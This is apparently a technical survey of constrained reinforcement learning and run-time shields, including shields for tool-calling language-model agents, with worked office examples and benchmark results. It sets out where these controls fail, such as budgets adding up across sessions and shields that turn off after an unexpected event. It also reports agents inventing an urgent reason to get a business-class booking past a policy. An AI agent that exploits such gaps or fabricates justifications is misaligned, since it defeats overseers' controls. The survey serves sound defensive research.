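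A designer who must use a discounted constraint can tighten its limit instead. Every violation up to step T counts for at least γᵀ, so a discounted limit of dγᵀ keeps the violation probability by step T to d or less. For d = 0.01 and T = 50, this limit is about 0.00005. It is safe but stricter than necessary, because a violation at step 1 counts for 0.9 and so can have a probability of at most about 0.00006. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that a suitable cost constraint can imply a probability limit without being equivalent to it. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) keeps the discounting and derives a safe horizon within which its guarantee holds. By the same inequality, a discounted limit of 0.01 guarantees a violation probability below 10% only up to step 21.

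A subprocess constraint catches the violation at step 50, because the expected cost from that step onwards is 1. It can still miss a small, constant risk. With γ = 0.9, a risk of 0.1% at every step has an expected discounted cost of 0.0099 from any point, which is below a threshold of 0.01, so the constraint allows it. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of a violation is about 63%.

Ho and colleagues' rule for their rover has a different weakness. It adds the cost so far to the expected future cost and compares the total with the original limit. Because the future cost is discounted, the limit on it grows by a factor of 1/γ with each zero-cost step. With γ = 0.9, an initial limit of 0.1 exceeds 1 after 22 such steps, and the agent is then allowed to act in a way that is certain to violate the constraint.

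### How budgets accumulate

A company may approve a limit of 1% for one session and then run the agent a hundred times. If the sessions are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Every session has kept to its limit, and the expected number of violations is 1.

That expected number stays the same if the sessions aren't independent, but the chance of at least one violation can then be anywhere from 1%, if all the sessions fail together, to 100%, if exactly one session in each set of a hundred fails. Because this chance can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, the company can keep it to 1% by limiting each of the hundred sessions to a 0.01% risk, whether or not they are independent. Limits on different rules add up in the same way, so twenty rules with a limit of 1% each allow up to a 20% chance of breaking at least one in a single session.

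Dividing the budget among sessions doesn't reduce the total reward in the office example. A session with a limit of d earns 6 + 3d, so a total allowance of 0.1 adds 0.3 to the overall reward whether one session uses it or a hundred sessions share it. In a model where each further violation brings less extra reward, identical sessions do best with equal shares. The company must either know the number of sessions in advance or keep a running balance and stop allowing any risk when it reaches zero.

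### Wrong transition probabilities

The linear program treats transition probabilities as exact, but *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) points out that they usually come from past data and contain errors. In the version of the office where the public search comes back empty one time in five, the budget policy reads the file with probability 0.082 at each visit to the start, or 0.1 over a whole run. If the search comes back empty half the time, the agent returns to the start more often, and the total rises to 0.082/(1 − 0.918 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15. If it comes back empty nine times in ten, the total is 0.47, so an attacker who can block the public sources can make the leak almost certain without tampering with the agent.

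Under the hard constraint, the agent searches until it finds something and then sends. If the probability estimates are wrong, the agent needs more or fewer searches than predicted, but it still never sends uncleared text. The program deletes actions according to the monitor's table, which contains no probabilities, so errors in the estimates can't restore a deleted action.

This protection holds only if the monitor is correct and the agent has a permitted action in every state it actually reaches, including states that are impossible under the model. Suppose the agent can neither clear nor stop, and the public search unexpectedly returns a copy of the confidential file. If the monitor recognises the file, it moves to "has read", where the only action left is sending, which is forbidden. This problem disappears if "stop" is always available and is assigned to every state that the computed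 policy never visits.

The protection is also limited to rules about the agent's own actions. A rule that no outsider may ever obtain the file depends on what other people and systems do, so enforcing it requires a model that is at least right about which outcomes are possible.

A violation budget can hold despite limited errors if the plan is designed for the worst case within a stated range. In the office example, if the rate of empty searches may be anywhere from 20% to 50%, the agent can read with probability 0.053 at each visit to the start. It then violates the rule in 10% of runs at the worst rate and 6.5% at the original rate, so it usually leaves part of its budget unused. If the true rate is 90%, which is outside the range, the agent still violates the rule in 36% of runs.

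Larger models make this kind of calculation much harder. Varagapriya's worst-case version multiplies unknowns, so it is no longer a linear program. It is also limited to stationary policies, which Varagapriya acknowledges can be worse than policies with memory.

### When no policy satisfies every rule

Suppose the company adds three rules to its ban on sending uncleared text. Every run must send a report, the agent must not use public sources, and it must never clear its context, because auditors want to see the text. The solver now reports that the program is infeasible.

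The flow equations show why. Clean material can come only from searching or clearing, so x₇ ≤ x₂ + x₃. The share of runs that send a report therefore satisfies

x₄ + x₇ ≤ x₂ + x₃ + x₄.

The rules require the left side to be 1 and every term on the right to be 0. Every infeasible linear program has weights that combine its constraints into a contradiction like this one, and many solvers can return them. The rules with non-zero weights are enough to cause the conflict.

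Another method is to remove one rule at a time and solve the program again. If the program is still infeasible, the rule stays out. If it becomes feasible, the rule goes back in. After one pass through the list, the remaining rules conflict, but removing any one of them would resolve the conflict. In the office example, all four rules remain, and dropping each one would allow a different plan.

| Rule dropped | Best plan | Value |
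| --- | --- | --- |
| No sending of uncleared text | r, s | 9 |
| No public sources | p, s | 6 |
| No clearing | r, c, s | 5 |
| A report in every run | r, stop | 4 |

An automatic procedure that chose which rule to drop based on reward would drop the ban on leaks, so the company has to decide for itself which loss it can accept. It would lose only output by dropping the requirement to report, while dropping the ban on clearing would leave the auditors with less evidence.

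Loosening a rule slightly may not help. The inequality above requires exceptions to the four rules to add up to at least one per run on average, so allowing leaks in 10% of runs leaves the program infeasible. Also allowing public sources in the other 90% makes it feasible, and the solution is the 6.3 policy again. The company has then replaced a hard constraint with a limit on the average rate of exceptions. That limit depends on accurate probabilities, and the exceptions accumulate over sessions.

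In Gan and Mandal's algorithm, an empty set of achievable pairs at the start proves that no policy meets all the limits. Because of the tolerance δ, the exact limits may still be impossible to meet even when the set isn't empty.

A limit that applies to every run can also be impossible to meet because of events outside the agent's control. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv in which the share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. Half of all runs enter a part of the model where this share is 20% whatever the agent does. In the other half, the agent can earn $20 per step with a share of 10%, or $10 per step with a lower share. Applying the limit to the average over all runs rules out the $20 option, because the average would be (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%. Requiring at most 12.5% in every run leaves no feasible policy, because the runs with a 20% share cannot comply.

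Chong and colleagues recommend limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. The unlucky half then has no limit, and the agent may take the $20 option in the other half. This is reasonable if the limit is meant for judging the agent's choices. It doesn't work if the limit is meant to cap total harm, because the average share of time in bad states rises to 15%.

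## Building a shield that blocks actions at run time

The linear program deletes every action that completes the forbidden pattern under a hard constraint. A shield blocks the same actions while the agent runs, along with any that would make a later violation unavoidable. Finding the latter requires the possible outcomes of each action, but not their exact probabilities.

### The construction

A shield for a hard constraint starts from the product model.

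1. Take every product state in which the monitor has not reached "violated".
2. Remove each state in which every available action has at least one possible outcome outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.
4. In each remaining state, permit exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all stay inside the set.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe this as a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment then picks any outcome the model allows. The remaining states are those from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment picks. A one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one. If the procedure removes the starting state, no shield can enforce the rule. Otherwise the agent always has a permitted action, because step 2 removes every state without one.

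*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives an algorithm that works backwards instead of scanning all the states on each pass. Whenever it removes a state, it finds the states that lead there and deletes the actions responsible. Each state can lose each action only once, so the running time is roughly proportional to the number of transitions in the model.

The resulting shield also blocks as little as it can. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, a violation would be possible after that action whatever the agent did next. A coarse model is consistent with more environments than a precise one, so it leads to more blocking.

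### When the monitor's table is enough

In the office, step 2 removes nothing because the agent can stop in every live state, and stopping doesn't complete the pattern or leave anything running that could complete it later. The shield therefore only has to look up the proposed action in the monitor's table and block it if the next state is "violated". This works without a model of the environment for any pattern that consists only of the agent's own actions, as long as the agent may always stop.

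The shortcut fails if something other than the agent can complete the pattern. Suppose a colleague has scheduled a message that the agent cannot cancel. The agent can take only one action before the mail program copies the working context into the message and sends it, so clearing the context as the second action would be too late. This case has four states.

| State | Action | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
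| start | r | has read |
| start | p or stop | clean |
| has read | c or stop | violated |
| clean | any | clean |
| violated | any | violated |

In "clean", the message leaves without confidential text. The procedure begins with the set of states "start", "has read" and "clean". The first pass removes "has read" because both of its actions lead to "violated". On the second pass, r leads from "start" to a state outside the set, but p and stop do not, so "start" remains and the procedure ends. The finished shield blocks r in "start".

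A shield that checked only the monitor's table would permit r, because reading alone does not complete a forbidden sequence. It could not prevent the leak after that, because the mail program, not the agent, does the sending.

If the agent had time for two actions before the message left, the shield would permit r but would then permit only c. Stopping is always harmless in the original office, but it would now cause a leak. The water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues similarly requires look-ahead because the water level keeps changing after the controller moves the valve. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

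In their construction, if the environment does something that the model rules out, the agent counts as having won the game, and the shield permits every action from then on. The construction allows this because a shield only has to work in environments that match its model. In an office, one unexpected event would therefore switch off the protection. A designer can avoid this by having the shield fall back on the monitor's table, or on a short list of harmless actions, whenever the model turns out to be wrong.

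### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield that lists the safe actions in advance needs an agent that can choose from the list. A shield that corrects the agent's choice afterwards works with any agent, even one that has a fixed policy and no information about the shield, but it has to supply a replacement for the blocked action.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the designer choose any safe action as the replacement, as long as the choice stays the same. In the office example, the choice affects the reward. If the agent reads and then tries to send, replacing the send with stop ends the run with a reward of 4, while replacing it with c lets the agent send on its next turn, for a total of 5. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, such as s, then c, then stop, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

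Security researchers have studied which policies a monitor can enforce with different kinds of intervention. Schneider's monitors, which can only halt the program, can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite point in the run and cannot be repaired later. The office rule has this property, but "every read must eventually be followed by a clear" does not, because the agent might still clear after any finite history.

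*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. In the office, such a monitor can insert c before the proposed send, which turns r, s into r, c, s, worth 5, without another decision by the agent. It can also enforce some policies that a halting monitor cannot. Suppose every outgoing report needs a log entry, which may come after the report. A halting monitor cannot determine at the time of the send whether the entry will follow, but an editing monitor can hold the report until the agent writes the entry and then release both.

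Holding an action back works only if the agent can carry on without its result. A monitor can delay a report, but it cannot usefully delay a read if the agent needs the file's contents to decide what to do next. Cano and colleagues separate shields from edit automata in general on this point, because a shield has to respond at once and may interfere only when necessary. Basin et al. also distinguish the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, a limit that the scheduled message illustrates.

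### Acting with and without knowledge of the shield

If the agent ignores the shield when planning, it reads first, the shield blocks the send, and the agent gets at most 5. When it plans instead in the product model with the blocked actions deleted, it chooses p, then s, and gets 6, the same value as the linear program.

A learning agent can reach 6 without a plan, but only if it has the right information. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. If the learner can see the monitor state, its estimates in the office approach these values:

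| State | Action | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| material in hand, clean | s | 5 | 5 |
| material in hand, has read | c | −4 + 5 | 1 |
| start | r | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| start | p | 1 + 5 | 6 |

The learner therefore comes to prefer p. If it can't see the monitor state, r and p both seem to lead to the same state, "material in hand", so the method adds the same estimate of future reward to both. Once the estimates settle, r looks better than p by 4 − 1 = 3, so the agent keeps reading the file no matter how much longer it trains, and gets at most 5.

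Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner can see both the environment's state and the shield's. The shield and the environment then form an ordinary MDP, so any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the shield in place. If the shield corrects the learner's choices, it must select replacements with probabilities that do not change over time. The learner needs to see the shield's state unless the environment's state already reveals it.

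If learning converges, it reaches the best policy that the shield permits. With an exact model of the possible outcomes, this is also the best policy that follows the rule. With a coarser model, the shield may block some better policies that would have been safe.

When the shield replaces an action, the learner can record either a penalty for the blocked action or the reward that the replacement earned. With either method, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot in a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two areas without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. Among the shielded learners, only the one that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. This fits the idea that a penalty can discourage useful behaviour near the blocked action, though one small task is weak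 evidence for it.

Shielding did not slow learning in their other tests. With a shield, a simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed, and it learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing when the simulation ended. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the agent's scores improved at about the same rate as without the shield.

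### How much the shield has to remember

For the twenty separate file rules, the linear program must list more than a million monitor states, but a shield stores only the current one, in twenty bits. The shield needs no advance computation, because the patterns consist only of the agent's own actions and the agent can always stop.

Most of this advantage disappears for rules that require look-ahead, because step 2 of the construction examines product states and so must cover the same million monitor states as the linear program. If designers instead build one small shield per rule and permit an action only when every shield permits it, the agent can be left with no permitted action.

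Shields built separately for two rules can leave the agent with no action that both permit. Suppose the agent has two working contexts, each with its own shield and scheduled message, and time for three actions before both messages leave. It reads a confidential file into the first context and another into the second. Both shields permit both reads, because after each read there is still time to clear the context that the shield protects. With one action left, one shield permits only clearing the first context, and the other permits only clearing the second. A single shield built for both rules would have blocked the second read. This conflict cannot arise if stopping is always safe, because every shield then permits stopping.

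A shield can also remember the last few steps of the run instead of a monitor state. Cano and colleagues use such history windows for rules about motion. A car's speed depends on its last two positions, its acceleration on the last three, and its jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) on the last four. In general, a rule of order k concerns k + 1 consecutive states. The shield needs to store only k of them, because the possible next state is the last one.

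They also prove that for k of 2 or more, some rules cannot be enforced by a controller that remembers fewer than k states. In their example, the environment reveals a 0 or a 1, the controller passes through k − 1 identical cells, and it must then repeat the number. With a shorter memory, the controller remembers only the identical cells by that point.

The time needed to compute such a shield grows quickly with k, in proportion to |S|ᵏ⁺¹ × |A| for |S| states and |A| actions. For 100 positions, 5 actions and k = 3, this product is 500 million. If the car can enter each position from at most ten others and leave it for at most ten others, considering only the histories that can occur reduces the figure to 100 × 10³ × 5 = 500,000.

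Cano and colleagues reduce the computation further by solving the rules in order, starting with speed, then acceleration, and so on. At each step they discard histories that already fail a simpler rule. They tested this on a grid of about 57,000 positions with limits on the first four derivatives of position. The layered method took 19 seconds and just under a gigabyte of memory. Solving for all the limits at once took 48 seconds and about 2.5 gigabytes, and a simpler method that stored one extra state exceeded the 60-second time limit. On a somewhat larger grid with looser limits, where the simpler rules eliminated almost nothing, all three methods ran out of time.

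A monitor automaton is usually a better way to track forbidden patterns than a fixed window of recent actions. With five possible actions and a contiguous pattern of length 11, the last ten actions can form 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different windows, but the automaton needs only 11 live states. A fixed window also cannot enforce a scattered pattern, whose actions need not be consecutive, because the agent can take other actions until the pattern's first action drops out of the window.

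### Limiting the risk of each action

A hard shield blocks any action that has any chance of making a violation unavoidable. If the scheduled message left early in only one run in a thousand, a hard shield would still block a read that the agent would normally have time to clear. In some environments every action carries this risk, so no hard shield exists.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, permit some risk instead. For each action a, they compute v(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. With v* for the lowest of these values among the available actions, the shield permits a if

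δ × v(a) ≤ v*.

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, at 0.5 it permits actions with up to twice the lowest possible risk, and at 0 it permits everything. Because the test compares actions with one another, the agent always has at least one permitted action, even when every action is dangerous. But if some action has no risk, v* is 0, and the shield permits only risk-free actions for every δ above 0.

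A fixed cap on each action's risk avoids that problem but doesn't limit the total. Suppose the shield permits any action with v(a) of at most 10%. The agent takes two actions in a row that each have a 6% risk, although a riskless action is available both times. Both pass the test, because v(a) assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on. The probability of a violation is

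1 − 0.94² = 0.1164,

or 11.64%. After ten such actions it is about 46%.

The relative test has the same weakness, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can violate the rule with high probability. They consider assuming the worst later behaviour instead of the best, which would give a guarantee but could leave the agent with no permitted action.

Their shields still helped in practice. In the game Pac-Man, the shield looked ten steps ahead and estimated the chance that a ghost would catch the player. It raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost, and from 4% to 40% in a larger maze with two. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the learner won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded. Its scores were still much better with the shield.

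The shield's model left out the dots that the player collects, since they don't affect safety. This reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² in one maze. Even so, the computation for the largest maze took almost six hours on a single processor core.

### Why a risk limit forces a choice

Ideally, a shield would keep every policy's violation probability within a limit and never interfere with a policy that already stays within it. The hard shield does both when the limit is 0. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that does both.

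The counterexample has five states and has a simple office equivalent. Half of all tasks come from client A and half from client B. In every task, the agent starts with uncleared confidential material and can either send it, which is a leak, or clear it. The probability of a leak must not exceed 0.5. A policy that leaks only client A's material is within the limit, and so is one that leaks only client B's. A shield that never interferes with acceptable policies must therefore permit the leak for both clients, which means it also permits a policy that leaks every time.

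The limit is hard for a shield to enforce because it applies to all possible runs together, and a shield observes only one. When a task from client A arrives, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done for client B. The linear program avoids this problem because it fixes the agent's behaviour in every branch at once. For a hard constraint, the other branches don't matter because each violation is unacceptable on its own.

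Heck and colleagues describe two simple assumptions a shield can make about the agent's behavior in branches outside the observed run. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk along the observed run, weighted by the probability of getting that far, and intervenes when the sum exceeds the limit. In the example, a leak for client A adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield permits it. It permits a leak for client B by the same calculation, so the total probability of a leak can reach 1.

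A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible in every other situation. When a task from client A arrives, it assumes that every task from client B leads to a leak, which uses up the limit of 0.5, so it blocks the leak for client A. It blocks the leak for client B for the same reason. This is safe, but it leaves the entire 0.5 unused. In the experiments, pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as hard shields.

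There are better shields between these extremes. One could permit leaks for client A and never for client B, or the reverse. It could also permit a leak with probability up to p for client A and up to 1 − p for client B, for a total of at most

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated, because permitting any further policy would make them unsafe. A saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and the best one depends on the agent's goal.

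They therefore build shields from the agent's own behaviour. The method starts with the hard shield and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It permits each choice if, with that choice added, even the most dangerous policy the shield allows would stay within the limit. The order of the log matters, because an early choice of little value can use up so much of the allowed risk that a later, more useful one is rejected.

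The same method works without an existing log. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time it comes up, checks it, and may permit it from the next episode onwards. It must not permit the choice during the same episode. In the example, a shield that did so would permit the leak for whichever client came first, so an agent that always tries to leak would be certain to succeed in the first episode.

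Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks with three agents and three risk limits each. In a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, a version of Jansen and colleagues' shield that subtracts risks instead of dividing them allowed every action of a reward-seeking agent, and the agent reached a bad state with probability 47.9%. The shield built during the run kept that probability at about 1% while permitting 79% of the agent's choices. In a small corridor with a pit and a risk limit of 10%, the hard shield permitted 2% of a similar agent's choices, and the shield built during the run permitted 20%.

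These shields generalise poorly because they learn about individual histories. For an agent that moved at random in one of the drone-delivery tasks, they permitted hardly any more than the hard shield, even with a limit of 20%. A random agent seldom repeats a history exactly, so permission for one history is of little use later. Shields that use only the current state generalise better and did better in that task, but in the corridor with a limit of 10% they permitted no more than the hard shield.

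The shields used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory, and even the slowest handled about 700 queries per second. However, they need accurate transition probabilities, while a hard shield needs only the set of possible outcomes.

### Carrying the remaining risk through the run

The agent can also supply the information that the shield lacks. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), each state carries a safety level, the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there. With every action, the agent declares the safety level it will have after each possible outcome. The shield requires that the declared levels, averaged over the outcomes, do not exceed the current level, and that no declared level is lower than the smallest risk achievable from the state it applies to.

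In the example with two clients, the agent has to divide its allowance before it finds out whose task it will get. It can declare a level of 1 for client A and 0 for client B, or 0.5 for both, since either choice averages 0.5. The impossibility result no longer applies, because the agent has committed to a level in each branch and the shield enforces those levels.

The same bookkeeping stops the agent that takes 6% risks. It starts with a level of 0.1. If it takes the first risky action and no violation occurs, its new level q must satisfy

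0.06 × 1 + 0.94q ≤ 0.1,

so q is at most about 0.043. The agent can then no longer take another 6% risk with certainty. It can take one with probability 0.043/0.06, or about 71%, and must otherwise choose the riskless action. The total risk is then exactly 10%.

In the original office with a budget of 0.1, the agent can read the file with probability 0.1 and declare a level of 1 after reading and 0 after searching. This reproduces the linear program's 6.3 policy, under which the agent breaks the rule whenever it reads the file.

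Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy whose choices depend only on the environment state and the safety level stays within the limit, even during training. If the smallest achievable risks are known exactly, the best such policy is also the best of all policies that stay within the limit. The limit applies to the undiscounted probability of a violation, so late violations count as much as early ones.

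The method requires a model of everything that affects safety, but not of the rewards. It also requires estimates of the smallest achievable risk that are never too low. Ordinary value iteration starts at zero and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early would understate it. The experiments instead used interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

The experiments covered six simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and a risk limit of 1%. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training in all six. It earned clearly more reward than two established methods for learning under constraints, which seemed to learn the limit but did not find good policies in every environment. It was somewhat slower than an unshielded learner, and much slower in two tasks where the agent had to find a way around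 lava on the direct route.

PROSH, the later algorithm by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, does not require a model. It trains a neural network, called a cost critic, to estimate the lowest expected cost that the agent can achieve after each action. If the agent's choice would exceed the remaining budget, the shield replaces it with the estimated safest action just often enough to bring the expected cost down to the budget. For example, suppose the budget is 0.1, the chosen action has an expected cost of 0.3, and the safest action has an expected cost of 0. Ignoring the discount factor, the shield would substitute the safest action two-thirds of the time.

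The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the critic. If the critic's largest error is Δ and the discount factor for costs is γ, the expected cost can exceed the initial budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the excess can be as large as 2, so the bound guarantees nothing when the cost is the probability of a violation, which cannot exceed 1. The error is also hard to measure in an unfamiliar environment, where the bound would be most useful. The guarantee covers only the discounted cost, and the proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward applies only to environments without randomness.

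PROSH did better in practice than this bound suggests. In two tasks where a simulated robot had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit, PROSH kept the cost within budget throughout training. In two others, where a robot had to circle inside a boundary, the cost stayed within budget after a few early steps. In the hardest tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, PROSH kept the average cost below the budget, but the variation between its three training runs extended above it. The only method that was reliably safe in those tasks earned almost no reward.

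## Shields for language-model agents that call tools

A shield for a language-model agent needs a labeller to turn each tool call into a symbol that the shield can check. The rest of the procedure stays the same, but the guarantee now depends on the labels being correct.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the office agent has read the confidential file and has not cleared its context since. It now proposes to upload a document to a folder the company shares with a partner firm.

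1. The labeller turns the call into a symbol. The folder has outside members, so the upload counts as s.
2. The shield looks up s in the monitor's table. From "has read", it leads to "violated".
3. The shield checks the arguments against any further conditions, such as a list of approved recipients.
4. The shield executes the call, refuses it or suggests an alternative. Here it refuses and suggests clearing the context first.
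5. If a call does run, the labeller also reads the result, and the monitor moves to its next state before the agent receives the text.

The last step matters because a harmless-looking call can return confidential text, for example when a public search returns a copy of the file. A refused call does not change the monitor's state.

The shield looks up the table and compares arguments deterministically, so the same record and labels always give the same verdict. Labelling can also be deterministic, for example when ordinary code looks up who has access to a folder. A language model writes the proposed call, may label free text, and may have translated the company's policy into formal rules beforehand. The shield is meant to catch mistakes in the proposed call, but it does not protect against mistakes in the labels or rules.

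### Agent-C: a solver check while the model writes

Kamath and colleagues built a shield named Agent-C for the kind of failure they found in the simulated shop, where an agent disclosed an order without confirming the customer's identity. Developers write rules with five predicates: "Before", "After", "Seq" (one call followed at some point by another), "Forall" and "Exists". Agent-C translates them into first-order logic, which can make statements about all or some points in a history. "Before" with the calls P and P′, for example, becomes

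for every time t: if the call at t is P and φ₁ holds, then at some earlier time the call was P′ and φ₂ holds.

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions on the arguments, the earlier call's output or data stored by the tools. In the shop, P looks up an order and P′ finds a customer by email address. φ₂ requires that P′ succeeded and that the customer it found owns the order, so customers who prove their identity still can't look up someone else's order. The history might not show who owns an order, so Agent-C reads this from the shop's database through functions that the tool's developers supply.

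When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and passes the extended history to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Z3 looks for a continuation of the history that satisfies every rule. If it finds one, the call may run. If it proves that none exists, or gives no answer within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call, so a slow solver may block a call that follows the rules but won't let through one that breaks them.

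This test is more optimistic than the game used to compute an ordinary shield, in which the environment may pick the worst outcome. Suppose an agent that opens a refund must later close it, and closing requires a successful approval. Agent-C lets the agent open the refund because the approval succeeds in at least one possible continuation. If every approval fails, the agent can't finish the session within the rules.

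After discarding a call, Agent-C has the model try again. With open-weight models, whose token probabilities are available to the surrounding software, it backtracks. The model rewrites only the argument if its type is wrong, but starts again from the tool's name if the call violates a rule. Companies that host commercial models don't expose all these probabilities, so Agent-C prompts those models again from the beginning. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's prompt. In a comparison on the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks within the policy with backtracking and 36.5% with new prompts. Backtracking wasted about 18 tokens per use of the agent, compared with 257 for new prompts.

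The rule language's temporal predicates cannot express the office rule if the calls carry no distinguishing data. Each predicate relates two calls, but the rule concerns three: a read (r), a send (s) and the clear (c) that must come between them. Without distinguishing data, each predicate depends only on the order in which the actions first and last occur. That order is the same in the permitted history s, r, c, r, c, s and the forbidden history s, r, c, r, s, r, c, s, so no combination of the predicates can tell them apart. A developer could instead have a tool store an "uncleared" mark and make the rule check it, which moves the monitor's memory into the tool.

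Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks that simulate customer service. They compared it with DynaGuard, AgentSpec (which enforces hand-written rules triggered by tool calls), and agents with no safeguard. They counted a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model and safeguard | Retail: policy kept | Retail: completed | Airline: policy kept | Airline: completed |
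| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
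| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |

The method's soundness theorem predicts the 100% compliance figures, provided that the formal rules express the written policy. The completion figures are more informative, because a shield that blocked everything would also score 100% on compliance. Completion rose with Agent-C for every model in the table, though AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. Part of the gain comes from the definition of completion, which gives no credit to an agent that finishes a task by breaking a rule.

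Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial scenarios for each setting, in which the user asks for something forbidden. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail scenarios. With Agent-C, no model did so in either setting. Agent-C increased the average time Qwen3-32B took on an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

### MENTOR: suggesting what to do next

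An agent may need more than a refusal to finish its task. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel task in which the user asks for business class but the company manual allows only economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but it offered no alternative, and 5 runs ended with no flight. MENTOR is a shield that also suggests a permitted call.

Before any task, one language model translates the manual into formal rules, another writes test histories and labels which should pass, and a third settles disagreements. Ordinary code checks whether the rules give the expected results, but agreement shows only that the rules fit those tests.

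MENTOR takes rules about order, written in linear temporal logic (LTL), and turns them into a game between the agent and its environment, like the one behind an ordinary shield. It then computes a strategy template from the game. At each of the agent's positions, the template marks the calls that break a rule or make a violation unavoidable, and separately marks the calls that make progress towards an unmet duty. The agent can still choose any safe call, including one that makes no progress.

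The travel manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for an urgent reason when no economy seat is available. For a trip from Toronto to Chicago, a run might go like this:

1. The labeller, which is a language model, turns the request into structured data: the two cities, business class and no urgent reason. This creates a duty to book the trip.
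2. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR refuses, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance.
3. The agent checks the distance, and the tool answers in free text that it is 700 km. The labeller maps this to "500 km or more", so flights are allowed.
4. The agent tries to book business class. The solver finds that the arguments break a rule and that "economy" would satisfy it, so MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy.
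5. The agent books economy. The duty is met, and it may end the task.

Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected the booking. MENTOR catches this because it uses the labeller to get the reason from the user's request, not from what the agent writes in the booking form.

MENTOR can put its advice in the tool's reply or change the probabilities of the model's next tokens. In the second method, it sets a token's probability to zero if the token can only lead to unsafe tool names. The names for booking a train and a flight start with the same tokens, which stay available as long as one of the names is safe. Tokens that continue a useful call get a bonus of 0.5, which grows by 0.5 with each step the agent delays the call. If such a token starts with a probability of 0.1 and nothing else changes, the first bonus raises it to (0.1 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.4,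 and the third to (0.1 + 1.5)/2.5 = 0.64. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because individually acceptable arguments can form a forbidden combination.

Anand and colleagues tested both versions on several sets of workplace tasks. These are the shares of successful runs in one set, Operations, which includes tasks such as installing software after a security scan. AgentSpec used rules generated by MENTOR's translation process.

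| Agent | No shield | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | MENTOR, advice | MENTOR, tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 26% | 34% | 20% | 61% | 58% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 62% | 71% | 34% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 63% | 69% | 39% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 72% | 84% | 51% | 79% | 74% |

The weakest agent gained the most. For Qwen3.6, the largest of the four, AgentSpec's plain refusals worked better than either version of MENTOR. Results also varied among commercial models. On a set of airline tasks, advice raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 47% to 65% but did not change Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 67%.

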